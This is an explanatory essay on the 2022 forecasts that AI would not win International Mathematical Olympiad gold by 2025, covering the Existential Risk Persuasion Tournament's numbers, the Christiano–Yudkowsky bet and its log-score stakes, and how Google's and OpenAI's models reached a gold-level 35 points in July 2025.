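# The 2022 Forecasts That AI Would Not Win Mathematical Olympiad Gold by 2025, and What Their Failure Shows

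## What the 2022 tournament asked about the Mathematical Olympiad, and what its forecasters answered

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, asked participants when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly mathematics competition for school students. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached a gold-level score in July 2025. The tournament's generalist forecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and its AI experts had given it 8.6%. Some people have since cited the size of that miss as a reason not to trust forecasters who doubt that AI will advance fast or that it endangers humanity.

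### The contest and its medals

Countries send teams of up to six students to the IMO each July. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, describes the format in its preview of the 2025 contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Contestants have four and a half hours to work on three problems on each of two consecutive days. Markers give each solution from 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Students must hand in proofs. A correct final answer without an argument earns little, so neither a person nor a machine can score well by guessing. Judging a proof takes a trained mathematician or, when it is written in a formal language that a computer can read, a proof-checking program.

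The score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the problems, because the jury sets the medal boundaries after marking. It sets them so that about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold, or some fifty people in a field of 600, which fits the "top ~50" in the rules of *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a prediction-market question about the 2025 contest. The gold boundary was 29 points in 2024, one point more than four complete solutions earn. In 2025 it was 35, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies' AI systems scored exactly that by solving the first five problems. AI systems do not receive medals, so "gold-level" here means a score at or above that year's boundary for human contestants.

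### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held the XPT from June to October 2022. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explained that people were quoting probabilities of human extinction from books and blog posts by single authors, who often defined the catastrophe differently, and that nobody had put the same carefully defined questions to a large group. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating the danger of biological catastrophes, but warns that they may still be wrong.

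The 169 participants came from two groups. Superforecasters, the first group, are generalists who earned that label solely by forecasting accurately in earlier tournaments, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of the self-selected people who enter such tournaments. Their record comes from questions that resolve within about two years, and the Olympiad result came a little later than that, two years and nine months after the XPT closed.

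The second group consisted of experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks and other dangers. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. Rose Hadshar, in a post written jointly with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers. The discrepancy matters little for the Olympiad question because only the AI specialists, who were few, counted as "domain experts" on AI questions.

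Participants forecast in four stages. In the first, they worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. In the second, the organisers put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third, the organisers merged teams from the two groups. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again. Participants gave written reasons for their probabilities at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words of argument.

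It is easy to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves soon, but most of the XPT's main questions concerned the years 2030, 2050 and 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already pointed out that the questions most useful to policymakers may take decades to resolve. The organisers therefore also paid bonuses for rationales that persuaded others and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. The second method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard about a question even when its answer will come too late to pay them for accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, despite the bonuses for persuasion, four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other.

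Taking part was also a lot of work. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one former participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for a teammate's reply. Another commenter gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. No forecasts could be changed after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

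### Two ways to score a probability

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* explains that forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Some tournaments add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. The log score, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better on both scales.

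Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance of snow tomorrow and Ben gives 12.5%, and it snows. Ana's Brier score is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and her log score is 1 bit. Ben's are (1 − 0.125)² = 0.77 and 3 bits. If the day stays dry, Ben does better, with 0.02 and 0.19 bits against Ana's unchanged 0.25 and 1 bit. The two scores diverge when a forecaster gives a very low probability to what happens, because the Brier score can never exceed 1, whereas the log score grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If Ben had given snow one chance in a thousand and it had snowed, his Brier score would have been 0.998, not much worse than 0.77, but his log score would have been about 10 bits.

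Under both the Brier score and the log score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p* can expect a Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

### The question and the answers

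The Olympiad question was a minor part of the XPT. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that each participant also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions and could choose to answer more. The organisers gathered too few early answers to the shorter-run questions to track how opinion changed during the tournament, so they report only final forecasts for these.

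Those figures, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for domain experts, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which treats the July 2025 results as the outcome. The article does not reproduce the tournament question's resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event happened. Such rules can matter a good deal for a contest like this one. In the prediction-market question *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, the rules allowed the AI to work in a formal language, held it to the students' time limits, and required the result to be reported within a month of the contest. The question's author adapted them from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold.

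Participants seem to have forecast a year rather than given a direct probability for 2025, since the Forecasting Research Institute captions its chart of the answers as forecasts of "the year in which AI will win a gold medal". Secondary accounts put the median at 2035 for superforecasters and 2030 for domain experts, which would make the medians ten and five years too late.

If the organisers did collect dates, someone had to derive the percentages from them, and the XPT's question about the arrival of advanced AI gives an idea of how. For that question Hadshar reports a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose a forecaster puts the 5th percentile for gold at 2027, the median at 2035 and the 95th percentile at 2060. The chance of gold by 2025 must then be 5% or less, but the exact figure depends on the curve that an analyst draws through the three dates. On this reading the superforecasters'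 2.3% would lie in the tail of the curve, where the choice of curve affects the figure as much as the forecaster's belief does, so it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 2.3% and, say, 4%. The experts' 8.6% is less exposed to this problem, and both figures are far below an even chance whichever curve is used.

"By 2025" covers three contests, those of July 2023, 2024 and 2025, because the 2022 Olympiad was over before the forecasts were final. A deadline in July 2025 and one in December cover the same contests, since there was no other IMO that year. Spread evenly over the three, a forecast of 8.6% comes to about 3% for each contest, and one of 2.3% to just under 0.8%. Forecasters who expected steady progress would have given the last contest a higher probability than the first two.

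Another reason for caution about the experts' figure is that few of them may have answered the question. On the date of advanced AI, Hadshar counts between 32 and 34 superforecasters but only 9 domain experts, and on another AI question only 5 experts. If similar numbers answered the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% summarizes the views of ten people or fewer, and two or three different volunteers could have changed it noticeably. The superforecasters' figure would be based on more people's forecasts.

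### What AI could do in mathematics in 2022

Two lines of research were public while the tournament ran. One was a theorem prover, announced by OpenAI in February 2022, for Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A language model proposed steps, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the researchers retrained the model on the proofs it completed. It proved 41.2% of the statements in miniF2F, a collection of formalised problems mostly at the level of high-school competitions, up from a previous best of 29.3%. Its successes included two problems adapted from the IMO. A proof that Lean accepts is certain to be valid, but people first had to translate each problem into Lean, and the prover was far from solving a whole Olympiad paper.

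Google's Minerva followed in June. It was a large language model further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and it wrote its solutions in ordinary language. It scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with short final answers, where the best earlier result was 6.9%. It did so partly by generating many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer. That method is no use in a contest that requires proofs, and Minerva did not check whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound.

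Given what the systems could do at the time, a low probability was easy to defend. One could prove some competition problems after a human translated them, and the other could often find the right number. Gold required four or five complete proofs out of six, on problems that defeat most of the world's best young mathematicians.

The speed of recent progress, however, was a reason to expect gold sooner. In mid-2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had run a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites it as a case of dramatic underestimation. The forecasters had expected about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but Minerva scored 50.3% that month, the same month the XPT opened. Anyone answering the Olympiad question that autumn could have known that skilled forecasters had just badly underestimated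 progress in competition mathematics. Steinhardt later repeated the exercise for 2023. Forecasters again underestimated progress, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* experts underestimated it even more, whereas in the XPT the experts underestimated it less.

### The reasons that teams wrote down

Each team summarised its discussions in a written rationale, and Hadshar quotes many of these on when AI will match people in all areas. The quoted passages are about general AI, not the Olympiad, so they show how the forecasters thought about the pace of the field but only indirectly why they gave gold so little chance.

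One team described its internal split as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members with short timelines extrapolated from the models of the previous year or two. They could add that AI research had often reached milestones sooner than expected, and that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for a weak form of general AI six years closer in 2022 alone. Members with long timelines answered that AI was a 75-year-old idea with a history of failed optimistic predictions. Several teams also recorded the view that deep learning had limits that more data and computing power would not remove, and that general AI would need a new breakthrough.

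These are serious arguments about general AI, but they carry much less weight for a contest with six problems and a mark scheme. A system can win gold without being able to run a business or hold a two-hour conversation, and the long history of disappointed hopes for human-like machines includes many narrow successes, such as chess and Go. One team noted that AI for particular domains had been advancing much faster than many experts had predicted, but set this aside because such AI "is not the same as AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That was a fair reply about the date of general AI, but the same observation was a reason to give a higher probability on the Olympiad question. Another team, explaining its forecast on general AI, warned that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI."

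## The bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Before the XPT opened, two well-known writers on AI risk had published probabilities for almost the same event. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, gave an AI an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, gave it 16%. Both thought AI would become dangerously powerful, and the Olympiad came up because they disagreed about how suddenly that would happen.

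### How the argument led to the Olympiad

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy gradually, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in September 2021, and the two then argued about it at length in text chats. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a digest of part of the debate, calls the two camps gradualists and catastrophists. Gradualists such as Christiano expect continuous progress, while catastrophists such as Yudkowsky expect an abrupt change around the time AI matches humans in general ability.

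Christiano argued that before anyone can train a world-changing AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one, which will already be useful and attract investment. Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a counterexample, since it flew when earlier machines had not. He thought life could go on much as usual until some prototype crossed a threshold.

Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about technology, but he and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a forecast for the next few years that reflected their large disagreement. Both men predicted the near future by extending current trends, and Yudkowsky's distinctive claims mostly concerned the last months before catastrophe. Yudkowsky also considered most of the future hard to predict, so he seldom held a confident view for Christiano to bet against. They discussed machine translation, revenue from AI coding tools and a machine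 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, without agreeing on terms.

Yudkowsky also named events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including good programmers earning $10 million a year and a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano did not expect the first, and expected the second only after the danger from AI had reached its decisive point. He did offer a forecast that there was a more than 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

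Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found something to disagree about in theorem proving. Christiano had said, with almost no thought, that the IMO Grand Challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if it were met in 2024, which Christiano gave about a 1% chance. When a reader pointed out that Metaculus gave about an 8% chance of the challenge being met by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled the figure to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into the matter before going higher. Christiano put it below 4%.

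Christiano, who had been at the 2008 IMO, then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He thought gold was unlikely in four of the ten years, tough but possible in another four, and easy to imagine in two. His main mistake had been to underestimate how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept his forecast for solving the hardest problem on the paper at 4%.

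### The terms, and an ambiguity about the deadline

In February 2022, when OpenAI announced its theorem prover, Christiano set out the two positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He thought there was less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than a 16% chance, that in at least one year from 2022 to 2025 an AI built before that year's IMO would be able to win gold at it under the Grand Challenge's time limits. Bronze or silver would not count for either man, and would not have surprised Christiano. They bet "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight each man's views should carry afterwards.

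Christiano made a separate prediction about the hardest problem in each of the same four contests. He wanted a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody could argue afterwards about which problem had been hardest. The rule picked problem 6, the last on the second day, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arranging things). In either case, the rule picked problem 3 instead. He gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the chosen problem in any of the four years.

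The two men had described slightly different events. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was foolish and could hide a real capability, so he restated his forecast as the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". If a company had finished a system in October 2025 that then solved that July's problems without having seen them, it would have met Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

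Traders later disagreed about the gap on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market set up on Manifold for the bet. Its creator ruled that the market would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success. One trader argued that a new OpenAI model should count if it reached gold on the 2024 paper, as long as it had never seen the problems. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest. In comments on Manifold, Christiano said that he would judge only by the 2025 IMO, and Yudkowsky, asked about doubtful cases, replied that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had been settled.

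Christiano eventually said he would have given a probability of about 10%, instead of 8%, if developers had been free to attempt the 2025 paper until the end of that year. A forecast that let an AI attempt any past Olympiad at any time would have deserved a much higher probability, because the developers could have picked an easy year.

### Why Christiano thought gold unlikely

Olympiad problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and a problem that is hard for a teenager may be easy for a program. A computer can turn a geometry problem into equations and do algebra that would take a contestant many hours. Christiano expected machines to handle most geometry problems and most inequalities in three variables. He also expected them to easily solve many functional equations, in which the unknown is a function, and Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions.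 Problems 1 and 4, the easiest of each day, were often nearly mechanical even for people.

Christiano was much more confident that machines would fail at the hardest problems, particularly combinatorics problems that each need their own idea. Human contestants who solve such problems tend to be the ones who win gold. A machine, however, might win gold without them by solving four or five problems from fields that suited it better, in a year with a favorable paper, and developers would have four annual attempts. This possibility accounted for most of the 8% chance he gave to a machine winning gold by 2025.

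He was imagining a fairly traditional theorem prover, and thought that if it won gold, it would most likely be in a year when 28 points were enough. He thought a large language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. In 2025, he estimated that the skills he had expected of machines would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years.

### Objections from readers

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter who had won a high silver medal at the 2016 IMO and had since sat on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, which is reputed to be harder. The commenter thought an AI was far more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, and that Christiano's ratio of two to one was therefore much too small. The commenter considered a geometry solver already feasible, and on a paper with two geometry problems it would earn 14 points. Solving the easiest combinatorics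 problem would bring the total to 21, and solving one problem in algebra or number theory would bring it to 28.

The 2015 paper was the commenter's best example. Its five easiest problems were two geometry problems that could be solved by brute calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, a Diophantine equation and a functional equation. A program built for those types might have scored 35 points and still been far from solving the sixth problem, which was combinatorics. Christiano found the argument plausible and agreed that solving the hardest problem was quite a bit harder than winning gold. He still expected a typical paper to have too many problems that a machine could not solve.

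Another commenter made the opposite complaint, and would have bet that an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem", as Christiano's rule defined it, than to win gold. The IMO's organisers choose problems that are hard for people and have little reason to care whether they are easy for a computer. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that a prover with the right tool could solve in one line. Christiano replied that there might be a 10% chance of such an inequality being the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Together these gave 5% from this route alone, which was more than his 4% forecast, but he had promised not to revise his numbers.

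Other readers thought both men's forecasts were too low. One gave gold a 30% chance, on the intuition that it would be easier than most people expected. Another sided with Yudkowsky and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but admitted he was uneasy that his position was the more extreme one. On Manifold, a trader bet the early price down from 58% to 40% and considered even that far too high. Such prices are weak evidence, since traders were staking play money that would be locked up for years, but they show that not all forecasts in early 2022 were low.

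### What Christiano said he would change his mind about

Christiano also wrote that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, the abrupt kind of change that Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Gold would suggest to him that engineering effort and decisions about where to spend it mattered more than slow, smooth improvement from larger models, and it would be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

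The first of these updates doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies that Christiano thought gold by 2025 was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. Given his overall forecast of 8%, the two probabilities are 12.8% and 6.4%. By the same arithmetic, four years without gold should have lowered his 25% only to about 23.7%, because he already considered that outcome 92% likely.

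Christiano also said that the bet would mostly test one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. He thought it would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It could not test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend in Olympiad performance to extrapolate. It also could not test his central claim, that progress is continuous where many people are competing and money is at stake, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic value.

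Christiano said he would update in the same direction, but somewhat less, if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. He would not update if an AI won a bronze or silver. He put the probability of that outcome at perhaps 20%, though he had not thought about it much.

### One bit against an eighth of a bit

The bet uses the log score. After the post appeared, Christiano emailed Yudkowsky and decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. If AI won gold, Christiano's penalty would be −log₂ 0.08 = 3.64 bits and Yudkowsky's −log₂ 0.16 = 2.64 bits, a difference of exactly 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour. If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth.

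A reader who trusts the two men equally would average their forecasts to get 12%. After a gold, the reader multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to it, so Yudkowsky ends up with two thirds of the weight and Christiano with one third. Without a gold, the split would be about 52 to 48 in Christiano's favour. Christiano would therefore need to win nearly eight such bets to make up for losing one.

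The unequal stakes are fair because the less likely outcome is worth more bits. Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits by his own probabilities, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits by his. Both men wanted to make more bets because these expected gains were so small. Christiano also encouraged Yudkowsky to name a probability above 16% if he wanted being right to more than double his relative weight.

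One commenter thought that even doubling Yudkowsky's relative weight after a gold was much too strong, and would have multiplied it by only about 1.05. Neither man had spent much effort on the question, and a gold in 2025 would mean less than one in 2022. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage about doubling into a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people wanted to know whose picture of AI was right. Readers also had other evidence about both men that overlapped with the result. The 1 bit is a correct score for two forecasts of one event, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone should trust either man about AI in general.

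### Christiano's notes before the 2025 contest

Shortly before the July 2025 Olympiad, with Manifold's market at 45%, Christiano posted a comment on how he would judge the result. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. Proofs could be in ordinary or formal language, and human operators could translate the problems into formal language as long as the translation did not meaningfully help. He would not count partial credit. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

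The system had to keep to the students' daily time limit. It could generate many candidate proofs, but had to choose one to submit. A company could not run a hundred separate full-length attempts and report the best. "Built before the IMO" meant that the software was written, the computers existed and the developers had chosen the version they would use. If the attempt took place within a week of the contest, Christiano would give the developers the benefit of the doubt about whether they had adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

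In the same comment, Christiano called his first reaction in 2021, that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach, a classic case of overestimating how hard a task in one's own domain is. Yudkowsky had also picked out the claim of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, which made it more likely to be a mistake. Christiano did not regard this first error as a failure to forecast AI, because he had corrected himself within a week, before AI had made any progress. But he thought the same bias, and a wish to stay consistent, had kept his final forecast of 8% too low.

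He thought unexpectedly fast progress explained more of the result. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected. That fits his forecast quite well, since an 8% chance of gold implies that gold would take progress at about the 92nd percentile or better. However, he judged the percentile himself, after the fact, and had never published the full distribution behind it. His clearest benchmark from 2021 was a median guess, made almost without thought, that in five years automated solvers would solve 10% of IMO shortlist problems, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities.

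## How AI reached gold level in July 2025, and how each forecast was settled

AI missed a gold-level score by one point in July 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of its systems together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28, while the gold threshold was 29. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the proofs.

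People first had to translate each problem into Lean, the formal language that OpenAI's 2022 prover also used. AlphaProof then searched for a proof with a language model and AlphaZero, the method an earlier DeepMind program had used to teach itself chess and Go. Lean checked every step, and the model trained further on each proof that passed. According to Gowers, when a problem asked for a number, AlphaProof generated several hundred guesses, ruled many out with simple counterexamples and worked on a shortlist. During the contest, it also kept training on its own variations of the problems. The slowest solutions took three days, far longer than students get. Because of this extra time, one more point would have reached the gold boundary without meeting the terms of Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet.

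### Market prices before the 2025 contest

Manifold's market on the bet had dropped to 40% in early 2022. It stood at 69% just after DeepMind's announcement in July 2024 and peaked at about 85%. It then fell during 2025, to about 40% just before OpenAI announced its result in July. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest and stood at 52% at one point before the results.

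The traders' comments suggest a reason for the decline. Leading language models had scored under 5% on the 2025 USAMO, an American contest with the same format as the IMO. Companies had trained these models mostly on problems with short answers that a computer can check, and the models took shortcuts when they had to write a proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 soon scored about 25%, still far below gold. Google had also published very little about AlphaProof since its silver-medal result.

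One trader noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money questions required an open-source AI. If so, the gap mostly reflected the questions' different rules, and the lower price was poor evidence that real-money traders doubted what AI could do.

In its preview of the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result for it. Almost all of that chance came from the possibility of an exam that AlphaProof could work through laboriously without creativity. Epoch AI expected less of general-purpose language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution to any problem. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, had told executives to expect bronze or silver, according to TBPN Digest's *Human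 teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

### The results of July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each company's language model solved the first five problems completely and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. The models read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, with no translation into the formal language Lean, and they worked within the students' two sessions of four and a half hours each.

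OpenAI's researchers described their work in a Scientific American interview, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). A team of three had started only a few months before the contest. They used an experimental general-purpose model without internet access or mathematical software, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Towards the end they let it think for hours instead of minutes, and the improvement on their internal tests persuaded them that it could win gold. The model submitted nothing for problem 6. Alexander Wei, one of the three, considered this a good sign, because language models often give a confident wrong answer when they do not know the right one. In 2021 Wei had predicted that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought other forecasters were too optimistic.

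Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Google trained it with reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on the IMO. By the companies' own descriptions, Google's system was therefore somewhat more specialised than OpenAI's. Neither company disclosed enough for an outsider to repeat the attempt.

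Three former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs for the company. They worked independently at first, then agreed on every score. Google submitted its proofs to IMO coordinators, the people who mark the students' work, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. Luong and Lockhart note that the coordinators checked only the solutions, not the model or how Google had run it.

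One coordinator doubted that even the marking could be called "official". *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Students' papers are marked more slowly, using confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent. The IMO also had no formal rules for AI entries. The mathematician Terence Tao worried that a company that sets its own conditions can run many attempts, submit the best and keep quiet if none is good, which makes its score hard to compare with a student's or another company's.

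These objections weaken fine comparisons between the two models but cast little doubt on the scores. Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could look for errors. A reader who replied to the coordinator's post checked the solutions to three of the five problems and expected both companies to get full marks on each.

The timing of OpenAI's announcement caused a louder quarrel. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the IMO's board had asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Critics of OpenAI said that the companies working with the IMO had agreed to wait until 28 July. A coordinator for problem 6 said that the jury and coordinators generally felt OpenAI had been "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company was not part of that arrangement. He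 had spoken to one board member, who asked only that OpenAI wait until after the closing ceremony, and it did. Google then got permission to publish on the Monday. The outcome of the forecasts did not depend on OpenAI's conduct, because Google's model earned the same score.

### How an uneven paper made gold easier

The gold boundary was 35. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 contestants scored above 35, and according to a blog post quoted on Hacker News, another 46 scored exactly 35. The jury usually aims to give gold to one contestant in twelve, which would have been 52 or 53 golds. It could not split the tie, so it had to choose between a boundary of 36, which would have given 26 golds, and a boundary of 35, which gave 72. Those 72 were 11.4% of contestants, the highest share since 1981. With a boundary of 36, neither AI would have reached gold level.

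So many students tied because of how difficulty was spread across the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems in steps of five, with 50 meaning "brutal". Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses his ratings to argue that the 2025 exam was unusually lopsided. The first five problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems since 2000 were rated 50.

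An IMO paper normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In seven of the ten years before 2025, gold took five solutions, so a contestant usually had to solve at least one hard problem. Gold also took five solutions in 2025, but none of those five problems was hard. An easy paper ordinarily raises the gold boundary because more students do well, but Problem 6 prevented this. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. TBPN Digest reports that 569 contestants scored zero on it and only six solved it, so very few of the students who had solved the other five could score more than 35 points.

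The five easier problems also suited the models. Problem 3, about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, can be solved by the obvious approach of trying prime numbers. Judging by students' average scores, it was by far the easiest problem in the third or sixth position since 2000, according to IMO statistics cited on Hacker News (2026). Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but the models had more trouble with it. A person can see from a picture that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, and Chen's solution explains this in a sentence. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it.

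The event that Epoch AI had given a 5% chance happened within weeks, because problem 3 was easy enough for both models to solve. The log score penalty for that forecast is 4.32 bits, larger than the penalty for Christiano's forecast, made more than three years earlier. Epoch AI was right that the models lacked creativity, but it should not have used a problem's position to judge how much creativity the problem required.

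A test on two problems from the 2024 contest gives a rough idea of how the AI might have done on an ordinary paper. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* reports that the public version of Deep Think, a variation of the model that won gold, failed all ten attempts at each of problems 5 and 6. Even with perfect solutions to the other four problems, it would have scored 28 points, one short of gold, unless a marker gave it partial credit. The test makes it quite likely that the model Google used in July would have missed gold in 2024, but doesn't prove it, because the public version was weaker, scoring 61% on the 2025 paper against the July model's 83%.

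### What was new in 2025

Epoch AI argues that other models could already solve problems of this difficulty, and that the 2025 result was mostly a gain in reliability. Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem with a rating of 30 in May. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved problem 3 of the 2025 IMO in one of four tries and earned substantial partial credit on two others. In each try, it wrote 32 solutions and picked one by comparing them in pairs.

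However, reliability matters greatly in a contest that gives little partial credit. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter their training data, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the 2025 Olympiad. The experimental models scored 83% with one submission per problem, and Epoch AI found no logical gap in any of the five proofs. The models had to recognise valid arguments without Lean to check them.

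In Kazan Federal University's *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths* (2025), Luong called the move from formal tools to ordinary language a "big paradigm shift". The change was real, though Luong had an interest in saying so. A year earlier, Google had needed two specialised systems, human translators and up to three days for a problem. In 2022, Christiano had imagined that a fairly traditional theorem prover might win gold if the problems were favourable. The 2025 problems were favourable, but the winners were language models, which makes the result harder to dismiss as the work of a narrow tool.

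### How each forecast came out

The Forecasting Research Institute counts the XPT's Olympiad event as having happened in July 2025. The superforecasters, who gave it a 2.3% chance, therefore receive a log penalty of 5.44 bits, and the domain experts, who gave it 8.6%, receive 3.54 bits.

Yudkowsky won the bet. OpenAI's announcement sent the Manifold price to 93%, and a commenter on Christiano's original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". The results met both the conditions Christiano had set out just before the contest and Yudkowsky's looser wording.

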